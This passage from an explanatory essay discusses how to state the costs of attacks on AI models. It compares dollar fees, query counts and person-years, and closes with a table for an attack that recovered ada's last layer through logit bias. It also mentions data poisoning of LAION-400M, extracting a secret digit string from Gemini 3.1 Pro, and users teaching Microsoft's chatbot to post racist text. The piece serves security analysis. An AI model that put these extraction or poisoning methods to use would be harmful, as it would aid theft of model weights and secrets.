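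If labour becomes cheaper, the cost of attacks that mostly take skill will fall more than the cost of attacks that mostly involve fees. For the attack on LAION-400M, halving the five days of programming would save $500, but the domains would still cost $60.

### Objections to using dollars

Prices go out of date quickly, as the $4 and $12 did when OpenAI deprecated ada and babbage. Fairoze and colleagues left xAI's Grok models out of their price table because xAI had retired those model names on 15 May 2026 and silently redirected requests to others, so later results would have come from a different model.

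Query counts go out of date more slowly than dollar costs, but the same number of queries can cost very different amounts. In Fairoze and colleagues' two-digit test, 10,000 queries cost $7.26 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $522.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72 times as much. Pro has a higher list price and also produced about eight hidden reasoning tokens for every visible one, and customers pay for both.

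The best solution is to publish both the cost in money and the number of queries. Fairoze and colleagues do this, and they take their token counts from the providers' own records, give the date of the list prices, and say that they used the standard rate rather than the batch rate. Readers can therefore recalculate the cost when a provider changes its prices. Fairoze and colleagues also explain that the attacker pays for these queries once and can reuse the decoder on every victim.

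Another objection is that governments may not care about the price. A country that can spend $1 billion on one operation won't give up because an attack costs $8,000 instead of $4. It may care about staff and time, though, because an attack that occupies 100 specialists for a year takes them away from other targets. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. For attackers like these, person-years are probably a better unit than dollars.

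Dollar figures also leave out what some attackers want. The Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot to write racist posts made no money from it. Someone who wants to embarrass a company may accept a loss on an attack that a criminal with the same skills would reject for something more profitable. A cost estimate can show who could afford an attack, but judging how likely the attack is also requires evidence about motives.

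A published cost can look more precise than it is. Fairoze and colleagues put the cost of preparing an attack on an eight-digit secret in Gemini 3.1 Pro at $33,374. Nobody knows the labour cost to within thousands of dollars, and even the best version of the attack guessed only 41 percent of the individual digits correctly, so rounding the figure to $30,000 would lose nothing important.

Broad levels avoid some of this. Estimates of $60 and $300 for the same attack both fit RAND's level 1 budget. Estimates of $800 and $4,000 also differ by a factor of five, but they fall on either side of the $1,000 limit, so the attack's level depends on which estimate is used. It is safer to give a range and say which levels it covers.

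### What a cost statement should contain

A useful cost statement needs about a dozen entries. The table fills them in for ada's last layer.

| Entry | Recovering ada's last layer |
|---|---|
| Result | The layer, up to an unknown linear transformation, with a typical error of 0.0005 |
| Access needed | A paying customer's account, with logit bias and five log-probabilities |
| Knowledge needed | None about the model's weights |
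| Amount used | Fewer than 20 million queries |
| Unit price and date | $0.0004 per 1,000 tokens in 2023 |
| Fee for one attack | $4 as published, or about $5 when recalculated from the list price |
| Computing | Not reported |
| Development | 14 researchers, hours not reported |
| Failed attempts | Not reported |
| Risk | None for the researchers, who had permission; an attacker could lose her account |
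| Type of figure | Measured, and a maximum for query fees only |
| Known minimum | None stated for this interface |
| Still possible? | No, because OpenAI has deprecated the model and changed the interface |

The missing hours could easily matter more than anything else in the table. If each of the 14 researchers had spent ten days on the attack, at $500 a day, development would have cost $70,000, or 17,500 times the published fee. Researchers could replace such guesses with real figures by recording their hours as they work, including time spent on failed attacks.
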